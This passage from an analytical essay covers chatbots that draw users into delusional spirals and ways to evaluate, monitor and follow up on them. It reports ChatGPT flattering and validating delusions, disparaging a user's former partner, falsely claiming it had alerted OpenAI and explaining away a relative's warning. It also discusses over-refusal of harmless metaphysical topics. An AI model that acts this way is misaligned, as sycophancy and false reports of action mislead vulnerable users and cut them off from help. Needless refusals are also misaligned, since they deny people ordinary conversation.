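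The researchers also replaced a single concerning reply early in a conversation, and the chatbot behaved better for the next five turns. If this holds for real people, early correction could prevent many later problems. But the University of Oxford warns that such deliberately difficult conversations can't be used to estimate how often problems occur in ordinary use.

#### Judging the whole conversation

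*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin et al., 2026) argues that tests should judge how a conversation develops, not just the final reply. Suppose two chatbots each give five bad replies out of 50. The first gives them at scattered points and corrects itself each time, while the second gives all five at the end. Both score 90%, but only the second leaves its user with an unchallenged false belief.

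The same problem affects a figure in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI says its newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Even at 99%, a conversation with 100 replies would have a 63% chance of containing at least one violation if violations were independent. If they cluster, most conversations contain none and a few contain many. Morrin wants developers to report when the first warning sign appears, whether the user grows more certain, and whether the chatbot continues to behave more safely once it starts doing so.

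Neither test covers the period before a reversal, when the chatbot is still useful. SIM-VAIL's simulated users are vulnerable from the start. *DelusionEval* favors passages that make sense without the earlier conversation, leaves out any that rely on uploaded files, and doesn't test memory across chats. A test for reversals could begin with weeks of help with budgets and emails, with memory switched on, and then change the subject.

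Such a test would have drawbacks. People who donate their chats give up some privacy, and *DelusionEval* found no reliable way to remove identifying details from longer histories. A model trained to pass may also refuse to discuss harmless subjects. In passages about metaphysical themes, an automated check classed 18.4% of replies as refusals, compared with 5.4% overall. Such refusals would annoy people who only want to talk about the soul. A good score also becomes less informative once developers train on a fixed set of test conversations.

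### Watching for change during use

After release, a developer could compare a person's conversations with their earlier ones instead of judging each conversation separately. In Brooks's case, the subject, the hours and the requests for reassurance all changed within three weeks. Each change can have an innocent explanation, since students use chatbots more before exams and novelists take up strange subjects, but all three together are less common. Brooks wrote to the US National Security Agency nine days after the question about pi, so even a weekly check might have caught the change before then.

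OpenAI has built a narrow version of this. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about worrying things a user wrote in earlier chats. A separate model writes the notes, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. ChatGPT uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's internal tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others.

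These results are hard to interpret because OpenAI again leaves out the underlying rates. It also doesn't report how often the system misses someone at risk or is cautious with someone who isn't. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. This suggests the feature doesn't make everyday chats worse, but it is little evidence of how the feature affects the few people it wrongly treats as in danger.

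The summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. They would not include a man who thinks he has broken the world's encryption, or a user about to put their savings into a bad investment, unless that person also mentioned one of those dangers.

Widening the search would further reduce users' privacy. To notice a change, a company has to link a person's chats and keep some record of how that person used to be, which may amount to a file on their mental health. Deleting the record quickly protects the user, but it also removes the ordinary months the company would need for comparison. The notes can also be wrong. OpenAI reports an average score of 4.34 out of 5 for their factual accuracy, and a mistaken note could affect how ChatGPT responds to someone in several later chats.

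#### What to do about a warning

OpenAI can also alert someone the user knows. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that an adult user can nominate one other adult, who must accept within a week. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user it may notify this person. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish in under an hour, before OpenAI sends anything. The alert gives only the general reason and includes no chat transcript. Human review should reduce false alarms, but it also means a stranger may read some of the user's most private messages.

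The user has to set up an emergency contact in advance, and may not know the feature exists. NPR (2026) found that ChatGPT didn't mention it to a producer who was opening a new account. When she asked about it by voice, the chatbot first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no numbers, and said the feature didn't yet work in voice conversations. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention expert, said it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. Offering it early matters especially for reversals, because someone who opens ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet has no reason to think they will need an emergency contact.

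Ending the conversation is the simplest response to a warning, but it can also do harm. Morrin cites psychotherapy research in which ending treatment too early was associated with worse outcomes, and compares an abrupt refusal to a therapist walking out when the conversation gets difficult. This doesn't show that any particular chatbot rule is harmful, but it is a reason to try milder steps first, such as telling the user how many hours they have spent on the subject or replacing the chatbot's agreement with a plain correction.

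### Warnings from other people

Relatives and former partners sometimes notice a problem before software detects it. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI over harassment by her former boyfriend. She alleges, according to the newspaper Mint, citing TechCrunch, that he used ChatGPT to cope with their breakup in 2024 and became convinced that he had found a cure for sleep apnoea. When nobody took the cure seriously, ChatGPT allegedly told him that "powerful forces" were watching him. She says she urged him to get professional help, but ChatGPT assured him that he was a "level 10 in sanity". It also called her manipulative and unstable, according to her allegations.

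The woman says she warned OpenAI at least three times, and alleges that its system had flagged his account under "mass-casualty weapons". This isn't a clear reversal, because he didn't begin with a practical task and much of the alleged harm fell on her. But if the allegations are true, OpenAI had enough information to look into the account and failed to act on it. OpenAI promises in *Our commitment to community safety* to act when it detects someone who may be planning violence, which leaves out many people whose delusions are ruining their lives or someone else's.

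A warning from someone who knows the user makes automated monitoring much more reliable. Suppose that a program detects 90% of users in a delusional spiral and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If 1 in 10,000 users is in such a spiral, fewer than 1% of its flags will be right. Now suppose that the company runs the same program only on accounts that a relative or partner has reported, and that one in five of those reports is justified. Then about 96% of the flags will be right, assuming the program makes mistakes at the same rate on these accounts. (All these figures are invented.)

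However, people could use such a channel to harass someone. The man in the lawsuit allegedly used ChatGPT to write clinical-sounding psychological reports about the woman and sent them to her family. Someone like him could also report her account. The company should treat a warning as a reason to look more closely, not as proof, and shouldn't tell the sender what it finds. Even with these limits, it would be examining an adult's private conversations at another person's request.

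Users also need a way to report, outside the chatbot, that it has harmed them. A less persistent person than Brooks might have believed ChatGPT's false claim that it had alerted OpenAI, and done nothing more.

### Asking again later

A few weeks after a user rates a conversation, a company could also ask how things turned out. This is *hindsight feedback*, the user's judgement after seeing the consequences of the advice.

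The main difficulty is that many people won't answer. Suppose 1,000 users gave a conversation a thumbs-up, 400 of them answer a follow-up question a month later, and 40 of those say they regret following the advice. The company might report a regret rate of 10%. But if none of the 600 who didn't answer have regrets, the true share is 40 in 1,000, or 4%, and if all of them do, it is 640 in 1,000, or 64%. In general, if a share *r* of users answer and a share *g* of those express regret, the true share lies between

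*rg* and *rg* + (1 − *r*)

without assumptions about the rest. The gap between the two limits is 1 − *r*, so asking a million users instead of a thousand wouldn't narrow it. People who had a terrible time may have closed their accounts, while people who were happy may not bother to reply, so it isn't obvious which way the 10% is wrong.

The company could narrow the range by following up more intensively with a random sample of the people who didn't answer. Suppose it offers to pay 200 of the 600, and 160 now reply, of whom 24 express regret. Between 12% and 32% of the 200 then have regrets, depending on the 40 who still haven't replied. If the rest of the 600 are similar, the share among all 1,000 users is between about 11% and 23%, apart from sampling error. That range is still wide, but it excludes the reassuring figure of 4%.

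Regret is also an opinion, so users' answers depend on whether they have discovered the error by the time they are asked. Questions about facts would help, such as whether the tax office accepted the return, or how much the person slept last week. Morrin suggests asking people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, and how strongly they want to continue. He and his co-authors also want researchers to link donated chats to health records, to see what happened to people who stopped answering questions.

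A single regret rate is hard to judge, because people also regret advice from friends, and good advice can turn out badly. A company could instead put the same questions to both groups in an A/B test. If users of the new version reported more sleeplessness or more failed exams than users of the old one, the company would have a reason to delay the release, provided that the people who answered were similar in both groups.

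Follow-ups are less intrusive than constant monitoring, but they still carry privacy risks. The company has to keep a record of what it is asking about, and a message asking whether someone is glad they left their husband could appear where the husband can see it. People could avoid this by choosing in advance which subjects the company may ask about, but the data would then have more gaps.

### Adults who choose to rely on a chatbot

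One objection to this monitoring is that adults may rely on a chatbot if they like. Many members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI are happy with their relationships and didn't ask anyone to check on them. A company that decides which beliefs are unhealthy could easily end up treating religious experience or an unpopular political view as a symptom. It might also prefer the definition of dependence that is best for its business.

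I think this objection is strong against secret monitoring and cutting people off, but much weaker against giving them information. Someone who relies on an assistant because they wrongly think it has checked their mathematics hasn't knowingly chosen to rely on unchecked work. Brooks repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether the theory was real. He was plainly trying to find out, so an honest answer would have respected his choice.

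People could also decide in advance what should happen if their use changes. Someone might ask for a message after four hours of use in a day, or arrange for a sister to be alerted. This respects their judgement at a time when they trust it, but they may later insist that they have changed their mind for good reasons. OpenAI lets users remove their trusted contact at any time, which protects people from an arrangement they no longer want but also lets someone in a crisis switch off the alert. Any rule strict enough to prevent this would also stop some healthy people from changing their minds.

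### What users can do

Users can run some checks themselves. A student can do a few problems each week without the chatbot, and an office worker can redo one spreadsheet by hand. A programmer can test that a backup restores correctly before giving a coding agent access to live data. These checks catch large failures better than small ones, since a developer may need hundreds of tasks to notice a 19% slowdown. They don't help with a decision that someone makes only once.

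When nobody can check an answer by redoing the work, it helps to ask an expert, which Brooks's friends were not. An expert may be expensive or may not reply, and silence doesn't prove the idea wrong. Someone close to the user can say whether the user has been sleeping or talking about anything else, even without understanding the theory.

Asking in a fresh chat is quicker, preferably with another company's chatbot or with memory switched off. The question should be neutral, unlike Brooks's first one to Gemini, and preferably present the idea as someone else's. A chatbot without the history may miss signs of danger, as GPT-5.2 sometimes did in tests by Nicholls and colleagues, so it helps to mention lost sleep, long hours or a plan to stop taking medicine as well as the idea itself.

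Someone who is already convinced is unlikely to do any of this, so it is best to make arrangements early, for instance by asking a friend to speak up if they notice a change. The user should also agree to talk to the friend before telling the chatbot about the warning, so that the chatbot can't explain it away, as ChatGPT did with a warning from Brooks's brother.
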